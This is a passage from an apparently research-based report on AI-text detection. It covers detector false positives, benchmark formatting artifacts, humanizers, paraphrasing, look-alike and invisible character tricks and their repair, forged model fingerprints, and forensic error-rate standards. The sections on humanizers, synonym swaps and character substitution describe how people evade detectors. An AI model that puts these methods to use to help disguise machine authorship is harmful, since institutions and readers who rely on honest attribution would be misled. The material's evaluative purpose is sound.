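Human editing can also change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers of English that the company Wordvice edited between 2018 and 2025. Each manuscript had two versions, one from before editing and one from after, with the same author and content. Wordvice's rules allowed editors to use AI only to check for mechanical errors. Jeong works for the company.

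The researchers ran 13 freely available detectors on both versions. The table gives false-positive rates for some of them on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot.

| Detector | Family | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability | 25.2% | 31.6% |
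| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Predictability | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A false positive rate of 100% probably reflects a threshold that doesn't suit academic prose, since Park and colleagues used every detector as supplied. A very low rate doesn't necessarily mean a detector is good, because one that hardly ever flags anything will have few false positives. Wang and colleagues, for example, abandoned Binoculars' official threshold because it flagged almost none of the AI text in their trial data.

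Editing had small effects compared with these differences. The same corrections made MAGE less likely to attribute the text to AI and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different changes for the same years, with a fall of 13 percentage points for MAGE instead of 9, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their exact size. Scores generally moved further when an editor had changed more of the text.

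Some detectors flagged more of the non-native writers' manuscripts after a native English speaker had edited them. In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged non-native writers of English more often than native ones, and researchers have often blamed a limited vocabulary and simple sentences. The increase after editing suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because a native speaker's edits should then have reduced the number of flags. Park and colleagues couldn't measure the gap between the two groups because they had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, and they didn't test a commercial detector. Their evidence does show that an institution could end up accusing nearly all of its writers if it picks a free detector without trying it on their old work.

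Detectors can also mistake formal prose by native speakers for machine text. The 2025 PAN test included 22 human texts from a partner competition, ranging from the Book of Esther to a description of cigars. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all the false positives among them to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. They also report an average false-positive rate of 15%, which is inconsistent, because two texts out of 22 could account for at most 9%. A treaty is impersonal and repetitive, as machine text often is. A famous one has probably also appeared many times in the models' training data, which would make its wording highly predictable.

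### Formatting that gives the answer away

Some of the best detection scores in the research literature have little to do with style. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of human and machine-written scientific text that researchers use to train and test detectors. In three collections of arXiv abstracts, the rates of four formatting features (line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes) were together almost enough to tell human from machine text, with AUROCs between 0.943 and 0.997.

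The cause was how the researchers had assembled the collections. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with lines typically 76 characters long, while the models' abstracts were unbroken blocks of text. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine ones, so a program that looked only for a double space would have been 99% accurate. A line break was a weaker clue because two thirds of the machine abstracts also had one.

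Unlike process residue, these formatting marks were mostly in the human texts and came from the way those texts were collected. A detector can learn to recognise the marks and appear to have learned about style. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting, the F1 score of a simple program that used 27 surface features fell from between 0.95 and 0.997 to about 0.75 or lower on the three collections, but hardly changed on the other seven. In three of those seven, formatting was nearly useless but word frequencies still separated human from machine text almost perfectly, so stylistic differences are real even though some benchmarks exaggerate them.

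To test whether existing detectors rely on layout, the two researchers gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones without changing a word. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the usual machine layout. Before reformatting, one public detector, trained on early ChatGPT answers, recognised only 32% to 44% of the machine abstracts. The human layout reversed 42% to 58% of those correct decisions, beyond any reversals caused by the control. (The paper's abstract gives 20% to 27%, but in the results those figures are the average fall in the detector's score.) RADAR's average score barely changed. In a collection where the machine texts had the line breaks and the human ones didn't, the effect on the first detector was in the opposite direction, which is good evidence that it was responding to the layout.

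Some detectors could therefore give an essay copied from a PDF a different score from the same essay copied from a word processor. Others would score both the same, because they discard extra spaces and line breaks before analysing the text. Detectors trained on the flawed collections had an F1 of only 0.33 on clean ones, about what a program would get by giving every text the same label. Standardising the formatting before training raised the F1 to 0.65.

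## Tests of detection after deliberate editing

Most of the machine text in the tests so far was not disguised. Someone who wants to hide a chatbot's part in a text can edit it by hand, ask another model to reword it or pay for a humanizer. Authors who look for leftover chatbot text usually remove it. Stylistic signals usually remain after a person edits the text, but humanizers remove them almost completely in some tests and hardly at all in others.

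### What people remove by hand

One careful read removes visible leftovers, and copying the words as plain text removes the hidden labels in a chatbot's HTML.

Nobody appears to have measured how often real users remove leftover chatbot text or stylistic signs of AI writing. A researcher would have to record what people paste from chatbots and compare it with what they publish. Glynn's collection can't provide this rate because it contains only cases where authors failed to remove the evidence.

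*Product versus Process* (Woo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. The researchers had Hong Kong secondary students write a short article with help from chatbots and mark which words came from the chatbots and which were their own. In the 39 articles analysed, a median of 89.5% of the text came from a chatbot, and students inserted their own words in a median of five places. These students had no reason to hide anything, and the researchers selected articles that were at least half AI text, so the figures can't be typical of all users.

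In screen recordings, 25 students drafting articles made 46 edits to material that didn't belong there, such as a letter greeting, a chatbot's outline or a prompt. The finished articles contained only three passages of this sort in the students' own words. The two counts measure different things, but they suggest that students remove some of this material as they draft.

Style is harder to edit out, even for people who are trying. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit a model's drafts of wedding vows, apology letters and similar texts until they sounded like their own writing. The participants also wrote some texts unaided. According to a program that compares writing styles, editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards the person's own style, but the edited texts were still more similar to the model's writing,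 by about 1.4 standard deviations. Yet the participants thought the edited texts represented their style just as well as the unaided ones.

The remaining gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the program compared each person's edited texts with unaided texts of a different type. The experiment also can't show whether people would have deleted a chatbot's remarks, since the researchers told the model not to produce any.

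### Writers who expect a detector

Fear of being caught might make people edit more thoroughly. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) gave 21 people a chatbot and asked each for two opinion pieces on remote work, one in favour and one against. Twelve saw a notice that a detection tool would analyse their submissions. The warned writers took slightly more turns with the chatbot (an average of 3.0 per piece, compared with 2.4) and spent about two minutes longer.

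The warned writers' texts hardly differed from the others'. On a scale where 1 means a complete copy of one of the chatbot's answers, the median was 0.95 for warned writers and 0.98 for the others. The two groups' texts also overlapped heavily in vocabulary, sentence length and use of contractions.

Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. The judges chose the warned writer's text in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach calculates that chance would very rarely produce this result, but the calculation treats the comparisons as independent, even though they reused the same 41 texts. One warned writer never used the chatbot. Without that person's two texts, the figure falls to 52%, and the habits of a few other writers could explain the remaining excess over 50%. No one faced a penalty, so students who risk failing a course might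 edit much more.

### The Notre Dame study

Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer, reduced detection far more than hand editing in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a University of Notre Dame study. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: one polished using only the abstract, one polished with the full article as context, and one written from the article alone. Pangram and GPTZero scored every version before and after Undetectable AI reworded it, using a threshold of 0.5.

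The table shows the share of texts that each detector flagged.

| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Polished, abstract only | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Polished, with the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| New, from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All three rewrites together | 80.6% | 86.5% | 55.8% | 61.6% |
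| All three after humanizing | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the lightest edits, but no more than 4% of the humanized rewrites. The researchers conclude that an honest author who has a model polish an abstract is more likely to face punishment than a dishonest one who uses a humanizer.

The strength of that conclusion depends on the labels, which are proxies. The researchers did not observe the abstracts being written, so they counted every original as human and every rewrite as AI. Treating originals as human is safe for 2013 to 2015, but some of the recent ones may have been written with chatbots. The 14.9% is therefore a mixture of correct flags and false positives in unknown proportions.

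The second assumption fits only publishers that forbid polishing. For publishers that allow it, Pangram's 80.1% on the lightest edits is a false positive rate, not recall. Even the lightest edit may go beyond what many publishers mean by polishing, because the instructions were to make the prose better and more human-sounding, with at least some changes. Pangram might flag authors less often if they only want their grammar corrected.

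Changing Pangram's threshold would not have helped much. When the researchers raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram still flagged about 15% of the recent originals and 80% of the lightest edits.

Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent originals in chemistry but 26.6% in theology. More use of chatbots, or a recent change in how theologians write, is a likelier explanation than that the detector misclassifies formal prose as AI. The researchers did find that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, but Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when theologians presumably also wrote formally.

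The study used only one humanizer with one combination of settings, and nobody checked whether the reworded abstracts still meant the same thing. Their average length grew from 180 words to 229, a large increase for abstracts that were supposed to keep the same content.

### Other humanizers and detectors

Undetectable AI was much less successful in the audit that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026. They used results from a public leaderboard that tested 11 commercial humanizers against seven commercial detectors, using 33 AI-written texts, including essays, emails and news articles. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's versions a 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for the most successful tool, WriteHuman. The texts, detectors and possibly the software versions differed from those at Notre Dame, so it isn't clear which of them caused the different result.

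Results also vary by detector and version. The Notre Dame researchers used Pangram 3.2 when they found a fall from 86.5% to 3.4%. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Pangram 4 and found that humanizing and other disguises lowered its recall by only 4.9 percentage points on average. Some of those disguises were probably weaker than a good commercial humanizer, but the difference between the two results is large enough to make any single figure for "humanized text" misleading. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) introduced a detector that caught 67% of humanized drafts on average, and between 46% and 87% in each of three groups of texts. However, its threshold allowed a 5% false-positive rate, which is high for judging individual essays.

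Using a humanizer to avoid a false accusation can make one more likely if a person wrote the text and a model polished it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reports that, after humanizing, Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer fully generated peer reviews but flagged more of those that a person had written and a model had polished. Three freely available detectors labelled every humanized review as human.

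### What humanizers do to the facts

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether humanized text stays accurate. Their program listed the numbers, names and passages in quotation marks in each source text and checked whether the humanized version still had them. Twenty of the 33 source texts contained at least one such item. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one item in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts.

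The tools preserved quoted passages least well, and none kept more than four of the 15 word for word. Only six of the passages were statements by named people, though. The others included sample sentences for asking a manager for a promotion, which a tool can reword without making anything false. Even when the researchers counted only numbers and names, every tool but one changed or lost a detail in at least a fifth of the texts. WriteHuman, the best tool at making text pass for human, altered 13 of 56 numbers and 8 of 23 names.

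Across all 11 tools, those that evaded detection better tended to alter more details, but with so few tools this could be chance. The checking program makes mistakes in both directions. An AI auditor agreed with 84% of its findings in a sample, and no human checked them. The program also missed at least one harmful change. One tool turned the advice to "rest 2–3 days before the event" into "take it easy the day before", and the program did not flag it because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

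A free humanizer did better on passages from US government agencies, losing fewer than 3% of the numbers and at most about 1% of the names. It still reworded at least 12 of the 18 quoted passages, most of them real statements, although its instructions were to leave quotations alone.

An editor can still check for altered facts after the stylistic signals have gone. If a quotation differs from the original speech, the author has to explain the difference, regardless of a detector's result. Like a fabricated reference, the mistake shows poor checking but doesn't prove that a machine made it.

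### Paraphrasing and synonyms

Some rewording makes machine text easier to recognise, because the model that does it adds patterns of its own. Shill and Nandi ran a well-known paraphrasing model on machine texts and tested nine detectors on the results. AUROC rose for five of them, including Binoculars, where it went from 0.85 to 0.94. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, all nine detectors caught fewer machine texts after paraphrasing, and Binoculars' recall fell from 74% to 68%.

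Paraphrasing raised AUROC but lowered recall at a strict threshold, and both results are correct. AUROC counts every machine text, so it rose when paraphrasing raised the scores of the many texts in the middle. Recall at a strict threshold depends on how many texts score very high, and paraphrasing left fewer of these because it made the scores more alike. A university that will tolerate few false accusations should care about recall at a strict threshold, and by that measure paraphrasing still helped people hide AI use slightly.

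Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with the free humanizer. It raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.54 to 0.65 and of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.57 to 0.69 on the government passages. But at a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars caught only 8% of the humanized texts and Fast-DetectGPT only 20%.

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had a small model, Mistral-7B, reword machine texts three times to sound more human. The detector flagged 95% of the reworded texts, down from 100%, so they were nearly as easy to detect as before, although Creanga and Dinu report that they became easier. The vocabulary of the reworded texts did move further from that of human writers. The same detector also flagged 76% of human-written research abstracts. Compared with the 98.5% of machine texts it flagged, that gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so a flag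 is almost no evidence of machine authorship. At a threshold strict enough to clear all the human abstracts, the detector caught 1.2% of machine texts.

In Shill and Nandi's tests, replacing words with synonyms reduced detection more than paraphrasing did. The share of machine texts that the detector Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%, and cleaning up the text did not restore it. The two trained classifiers' rates fell much less, but they had caught only about a quarter of the machine texts before the changes. For eight of the nine detectors, which model had written the text mattered more than any alteration. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly but did worse than guessing on text from MPT, an older open model.

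### Character-level tricks and their repair

Some edits meant to evade detection keep the wording but change the characters, either by substituting look-alike letters from another alphabet or by adding characters that take up no space. The text looks the same to a reader, but the detector processes different tokens.

These tricks can work very well on an unprepared detector, but most are easy to undo. Look-alike letters got 41% of machine texts past Creanga and Dinu's detector, but only 2% got past when the look-alikes were converted back to ordinary letters before scoring. A standard clean-up that many programs already use had no effect, so detector makers have to deal with look-alike letters specifically.

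Shill and Nandi had similar success. Cleaning exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters, and all nine detectors then performed as they had on the untouched texts. For texts with look-alike letters, cleaning brought the detectors back to at least 86% of their original recall. Converting every character that might be a look-alike worked worse than converting only those on a short list, because it damaged ordinary text and made four of the nine detectors flag more human writing.

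### Altering the human texts too

Researchers usually disguise only the machine-written texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. Shill and Nandi argue that this leaves out half the problem, since people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and formatting tools. They applied every alteration to both kinds of text, using 2,160 originals from each of two collections.

One simple detector that measures predictability had an AUROC of 0.75 on unaltered texts. Its AUROC rose to almost 1.00 when only the machine texts contained invisible characters, but fell to 0.58 when the human texts contained them too, because the detector was reacting to the characters. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, it flagged 98% of the human texts containing these characters, and all 1,440 of them in the second collection.

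The researchers tested 162 combinations of detector and alteration. When they altered only the machine text, detection seemed to improve in 39 combinations, and 31 of those improvements were statistically significant. When they altered the human text as well, none of the improvements was significant.

The 98% figure is a worst case, because the alteration was so heavy that the texts shared almost no three-character sequences with the originals. Normal copying and pasting is unlikely to do that. Lighter changes, such as misspellings and missing articles, left the false-positive rate at about 1%. Paraphrasing is a more realistic concern, because people do use paraphrasing tools on their own work. It raised Binoculars' false-positive rate from 1% to 14%.

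### Looking for signals in ideas

If rewording changes a text's style but not its ideas, a detector could examine the ideas. IdeaLens, a detector built by Rajendhran and colleagues, uses a model to reduce a document to an outline, which lists its points in order with a short description of each, and then judges whether the ideas came from a person or an AI. The researchers trained it on about a million web documents that Pangram had labelled, and reworded the outlines so that IdeaLens couldn't rely on the original phrasing. They also trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents.

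In one test, models wrote documents from plans of varying detail. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents when the plan was only a topic, but 7% when it was a full outline of something a person had written. Pangram 4 still flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines. In the opposite test, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated ones. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories, Pangram 4 flagged 8%, and ProseLens flagged none. In most of the stories that IdeaLens missed, the human writers had added new events or details.

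IdeaLens works fairly well on disguised text. Humanizing and other attacks reduced its recall by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.6 for ProseLens. Pangram 4, which relies on wording, lost less than either. On text from the same paraphraser that Shill and Nandi used, IdeaLens caught 78% and Pangram 4 caught 95%. IdeaLens may have caught less because the paraphraser had also changed some of the content. The tests therefore don't show that ideas survive editing better than style does, but they do show that a detector can ignore polishing. On data from the Notre Dame study, IdeaLens flagged 8.2% of the abstracts that a model had produced from a human-written one, while Pangram 4 flagged 96.4%.

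A detector that ignores AI polishing is useful only to an institution that cares more about who had the ideas than who wrote the sentences. In August 2026 Pangram labelled an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied, and the editor of the opinion pages, Paul Gigot, defended the article as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. IdeaLens put the probability that the article's ideas came from an AI at 98.3%. Rajendhran and colleagues caution that this score is not direct evidence of how he wrote it. The score also couldn't refute Gigot's defence, because a person can sincerely hold an opinion that a chatbot suggested.

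IdeaLens also tends to treat vague details, overconfident claims and missing drawbacks as signs of AI, though many people wrote that way before chatbots existed. It flagged only 0.01% of 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT, but a weak student essay may be vaguer than the average web page.

### Traces that editing adds

An attempt to hide AI use can leave traces. A Cyrillic letter in an English word is easy to miss in proofreading because it looks like a Latin one, but a simple search finds it. It shows that a person or a program changed the characters, but not who chose the words. Unusual characters can also appear innocently, since a bilingual writer may forget to switch keyboards and text copied from a web page can include invisible characters.

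AI editing also leaves stylistic traces. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text and "consequently" about 21 times as often, but "it is important to" less than a fifth as often. With ratios that large, even a few such words could be informative. However, the ratios come from only three models, so a word list based on one model's edits may not work for another's.

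### Which signal survives which edit

The table gives the likely fate of each signal. "Untested" means that no experiment described here measured it.

| Edit | Leftover chatbot text | Stylistic signals |
|---|---|---|
| Careful proofreading | Visible text goes, hidden labels stay | Mostly stay |
| Copying as plain text | Hidden labels go, visible text stays | Unaffected |
| Reworking a draft by hand | Probably goes, but untested | Weaken, but stay closer to the model's style |
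| Paraphrasing by a model | Untested | Often stay, with some loss at strict thresholds |
| Replacing words with synonyms | Untested | Weaken sharply for detectors that measure predictability |
| Commercial humanizer | Untested | Almost vanish in some tests, largely stay in others |
| Look-alike or invisible characters | Stays readable | Return in most cases after cleaning |

Style therefore survives ordinary editing better than leftover chatbot text does, and most people seem to do only ordinary editing. Neither signal is reliable against someone who proofreads carefully and has a humanizer that evades the detector being used. The two signals also overlap more in practice than in the table. Shill and Nandi noticed that some machine texts in one of their collections opened with a chatbot's introduction, which made them easy to detect. Some of the recall that researchers report for stylistic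 detectors may come from leftover text that a careful author would delete.

### Forged signals

Someone can also deliberately make either kind of evidence point to the wrong author. Leftover chatbot text is easy to fake because anyone who can edit a document can type a chatbot's apology into it. Even a string such as "turn0search0" is much weaker evidence if a hostile co-author had access to the file.

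Faking a detector's result takes a little more effort, but the two-sided tests show that it is possible. Invisible alterations made detectors flag nearly all of some sets of human texts. Cleaning the text before running the detector would expose this forgery. It wouldn't help an author whose draft someone else had run through a model, because the detector would correctly flag the wording as AI-generated even though the author wasn't responsible for it.

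Rewriting can also make one model's text look like another's. Companies and researchers sometimes use style to identify which model wrote a text, for instance to check whether a service has secretly substituted a cheaper one. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting could mislead this kind of identification, using summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. Four classifiers identified the right model for 86% of the unmodified summaries. After a rewriting system tried to make each summary resemble the style of a chosen different model, the classifiers attributed it to that model 61% of the time on average, and 70% of the time for news.

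The forgeries worked better for some models than for others. Summaries meant to pass for Claude's succeeded 40% of the time overall, but only 5% of the time when they summarized a scientific paper. An auditor can't count on that difference, because the researchers trained their system only on news and three other kinds of text, and a forger imitating a particular model could train on more of that model's writing.

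## Error rates in forensic linguistics and in disputes over AI use

A judge or disciplinary panel deciding a dispute over who wrote a text will want to know how often the method used to identify the author is wrong. Forensic linguists, who apply the study of language to legal questions, have no accepted error rate for their methods. US federal courts ask about error rates but set no limit, and linguists disagree about how to measure them. The closest thing to a limit is the 5% ceiling on false positives that presidential science advisers proposed in 2016 for evidence such as fingerprints and bullets.

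### What US courts ask

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal trial judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists the factors judges consider: whether the technique can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this scrutiny to experts who rely on experience, so it also applies to a linguist who presents close reading as a skill rather than a science.

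*Daubert* sets no maximum error rate, and none of its factors is mandatory. A judge could admit a method that is wrong 15% of the time, or one whose error rate nobody has measured. Many state courts have different rules, and universities discipline students under their own codes.

### The science advisers' 5% limit

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) evaluated six methods of matching physical evidence to its source and discussed a seventh. It did not cover authorship analysis, which poses a similar problem because the analyst also compares patterns in a disputed sample with patterns in known ones.

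According to a statistical appendix to PCAST's report, a method's false-positive rate "should certainly be less than 5 percent", and perhaps much lower for some uses. In *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017), the legal scholar David Kaye found no explanation of the figure in the report, but noted that statisticians conventionally treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20. PCAST wrote in a 2017 addendum that the acceptable level of error "depends on context".

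Kaye objects that a court needs to know a test's recall as well as its false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the recall divided by the false-positive rate. He imagines a test with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, which has a ratio of 7. If the evidence so far makes a match 33% probable, a positive result raises that to 78%. PCAST's limit would exclude this test but allow one with 8% recall and a 4% false-positive rate, which has a ratio of only 2 and would raise the same 33% to 50%.

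The limit on false positives makes more sense for screening. A university that runs a detector with a 5% false-positive rate on 10,000 human-written essays will wrongly flag about 500 of them, even if the detector catches every AI-written essay.

Kaye does support the report's main demand, that when a method depends on an examiner's judgement, someone should measure how often examiners are right about samples whose source is known. Linguists have given evidence without such a measurement. In a lawsuit over the ownership of Facebook, Gerald McMenamin compared emails that Paul Ceglia attributed to Mark Zuckerberg with Zuckerberg's known writing. Nine of the 11 features he examined differed, including the use of apostrophes, and he concluded that Zuckerberg had not written the emails. In *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution*, Juola notes that the statistical significance of this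 result and the reason for choosing those 11 features are unclear. Nine differences would be weak evidence if two sets of Zuckerberg's own emails usually differed in seven of those features.

### General error rates and validation for each case

Some researchers want to solve this with general accuracy tests. Carole Chaski, an American linguist, reported in 2005 that her computer method identified authors with 95% accuracy. She argues for testing methods on texts of known authorship, outside any lawsuit. Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, also favours automated methods and wants third parties to validate them. He would not test the examiners who use these methods, although Kaye's argument requires it.

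Juola uses the PAN competitions as a baseline. The 2015 authorship contest had 1,265 problems, with documents averaging 641 words. The best system on the English problems had an AUROC of 0.811, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That system would therefore have made many mistakes on disputed texts of that length.

Tim Grant, of Aston University in England, puts less weight on general accuracy and argued in 2022 that linguists should validate their protocol for the particular question in a case. Grant worked on the case of Christopher Birks, who murdered his wife Amanda in 2009 and then sent text messages from her phone. Grant compared 18 features of the messages, including spellings such as "wiv" and "dnt", and concluded that Christopher had written them. An error rate for novels by 50 authors would have helped little with that question. A better test would be to take messages that Christopher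 and Amanda were each known to have written, hide the names and count how often the protocol chose the right person.

There is good evidence that error rates don't transfer easily from one kind of text to another. Mikros describes an experiment he ran with Juola and other colleagues, in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek. The researchers identified the writers much more accurately in English. If changing the language affects accuracy, changing the genre, length or period may too.

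Grant's approach also produces a measured error rate, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. But it requires suitable writing of known authorship in each case. A university may have only two or three earlier essays by a student and may not know whether a chatbot helped with those.

### What several tests can prove

Juola suggests reducing error by combining tests. He calculates that if each test is wrong 30% of the time, two independent tests give an error rate of 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and three give 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

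Multiplying the error rates of independent tests correctly gives the chance that all of them are wrong. An expert usually needs the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong, which is higher. With two equally likely candidates and three independent tests that are each right 70% of the time, all three tests will be right in 34.3% of cases, all will be wrong in 2.7%, and they will disagree in 63%. The tests are unanimous in 37% of cases, and 7.3% of those unanimous answers are wrong. An analyst who followed the majority in every case would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

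The assumption that the tests are independent is a more serious problem, because they all examine the same text. An unusually formal letter may mislead all of them. Suppose 10% of texts are so untypical that every test gets them wrong, and the tests make independent mistakes on the rest. If each test still has an overall error rate of 30%, all three will be wrong 11% of the time, about four times Juola's figure.

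Juola's best-known case shows how an analyst can reduce this problem without removing it. In 2013 he examined *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under a pseudonym, after an anonymous tip that J. K. Rowling had written it. He ran four tests on different features, such as characters, words and phrases, and all four gave similar results. Rowling then confirmed that she had written the novel. Using different features makes shared mistakes less likely, but every test used the same novel. Juola also had to choose which other authors to compare with Rowling, and if the real author had not been among the candidates, all four tests could have pointed to the same wrong person.

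A teacher who runs an essay through three AI detectors and multiplies their false-positive rates will probably overestimate the strength of the evidence. The detectors' developers may have trained them on similar texts, and the same formal prose may trigger false positives in all three.

### Likelihood ratios and their cost

An error rate also doesn't distinguish narrow decisions from overwhelming ones. Shunichi Ishihara (Australian National University) and Andrea Nini (University of Manchester) use a framework in which the expert reports a likelihood ratio for the suspect's authorship and the court combines it with the other evidence. Zeng and Nini (2026) write in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* that this framework underpins the admissibility of forensic evidence. That overstates its role in US courts, since *Daubert* doesn't require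 likelihood ratios.

A method can produce likelihood ratios that are too large, too small or on the wrong side of 1, so researchers need a way to test them. They often use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. They apply the method to many pairs of texts, some by the same author and some by different authors, and calculate:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-author pairs]

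LR is the likelihood ratio that the method gives a pair. A perfect method would give very large ratios to same-author pairs and ratios near 0 to different-author pairs, so both averages would be close to 0. A method that always gave a ratio of 1 would give the court no evidence either way. Each average would be log₂(2) = 1, so Cllr would also be 1. If Cllr is above 1, the court would do better to ignore the method.

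Cllr penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of shared authorship adds only 0.014 to the total for a same-author pair, but 6.66 for a different-author pair. An expert who exaggerates the strength of the evidence can therefore have a poor Cllr while usually naming the right author.

In 2021 Ishihara tested a method based on the frequencies of common words, using Amazon product reviews by 2,157 people. The table gives his best results for three lengths of text. The last column gives the error rate of a yes-or-no test with the same Cllr, assuming the test is wrong equally often in both directions and its likelihood ratios reflect this.

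| Words in each text | Cllr | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.71 | 19% |
| 1,400 | 0.45 | 9.5% |
| 2,100 | 0.31 | 5.5% |

At 700 words, about the length of a short essay, the method was informative, but much less reliable than most people would want before blaming someone. By the same conversion, a test with Juola's 30% error rate would have a Cllr of 0.88, which is close to useless.

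These values come from one method and one kind of writing. In 2017 Ishihara combined three procedures and obtained a Cllr of 0.15 from groups of chat messages totalling 1,500 tokens each. That is much better than his later result for product reviews of similar length, which is another reason to validate a method on texts like the disputed one.

### The same standards for AI detection

Most of this research is about which person wrote a text, but the same standards can apply to whether a model wrote it. "Same author" and "different authors" become "machine" and "human" in the formula.

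Detectors at least have measured error rates. Pangram's single false flag among 5,000 research abstracts would easily meet PCAST's standard. An accused student could fairly ask whether that result applies to a history essay, especially since some free detectors flagged nearly every manuscript by non-native writers. To meet Grant's standard, a university would need to test the detector on human-written essays from the same course, preferably by students who write like the accused one. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 such essays without a single false flag.

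A detector's score also needs to be converted into a likelihood ratio. Without this step, a court has no reason to treat "100% AI" as stronger evidence than "90% AI". Zeng and Nini convert scores from authorship methods with a standard statistical technique that uses texts of known origin to work out how much weight each score should carry.

The main difficulty with leftover chatbot text is the false-positive rate. The rate of one human text per million in the earlier worked example was an assumption. Someone could measure the rate by searching an archive of human writing from before ChatGPT, but showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million texts without a match.

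Glynn's 34 suspected cases dated before 2022 don't give a false-positive rate without the number of papers searched from those years. If people wrote all 34, the rate would be 3.4 per million if the searches covered ten million papers, or 34 per million if they covered one million. Papers from before 2022 also can't show how often people quote chatbots now, when far more people write about them.

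A court might still accept a string such as "turn0search0" without a precise error rate, because a witness can demonstrate how ChatGPT produces it and how it ends up in copied text. Coincidence is then the least likely innocent explanation, and the accused is more likely to say that a co-author pasted the text, that a chatbot only corrected the grammar, or that someone planted the string. A false-positive rate from old papers can't help test these explanations, but file histories and testimony might.

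Like AUROC, Cllr would make leftover text look almost worthless as evidence. In the worked example, a search for the phrase would have a Cllr of about 0.9975, compared with 0.28 for the example detector, because nearly all texts lack the phrase. This score is no reason to dismiss the phrase in the rare text that contains it.

Mikros doubts that current detectors meet the *Daubert* and *Kumho* standards. He cites their high false-positive rates for non-native writers of English and the use of disguises such as look-alike letters to evade them. The disguises are easier to deal with than the false positives, since converting the letters back mostly restored detection in later tests. He recommends measuring error and bias across different groups of writers and replacing yes-or-no answers with results that people can examine.

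His review also describes a problem that chatbots create for traditional authorship analysis, which assumes that each person writes in a distinctive and fairly stable way. Twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the Unabomber's manifesto to other writing by Ted Kaczynski. A chatbot asked to polish the manifesto could have removed many of them. A linguist who finds that a text doesn't match a suspect's known writing therefore now has to consider whether someone else wrote it or the suspect used a chatbot.

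### Imitating a particular person

A model might also help someone write in another person's style, as people have tried to do without one. After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie, he sent emails in her name for almost three years. He noticed her frequent semicolons and copied the habit, but Zeng and Nini recount that linguists caught the imitation because he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

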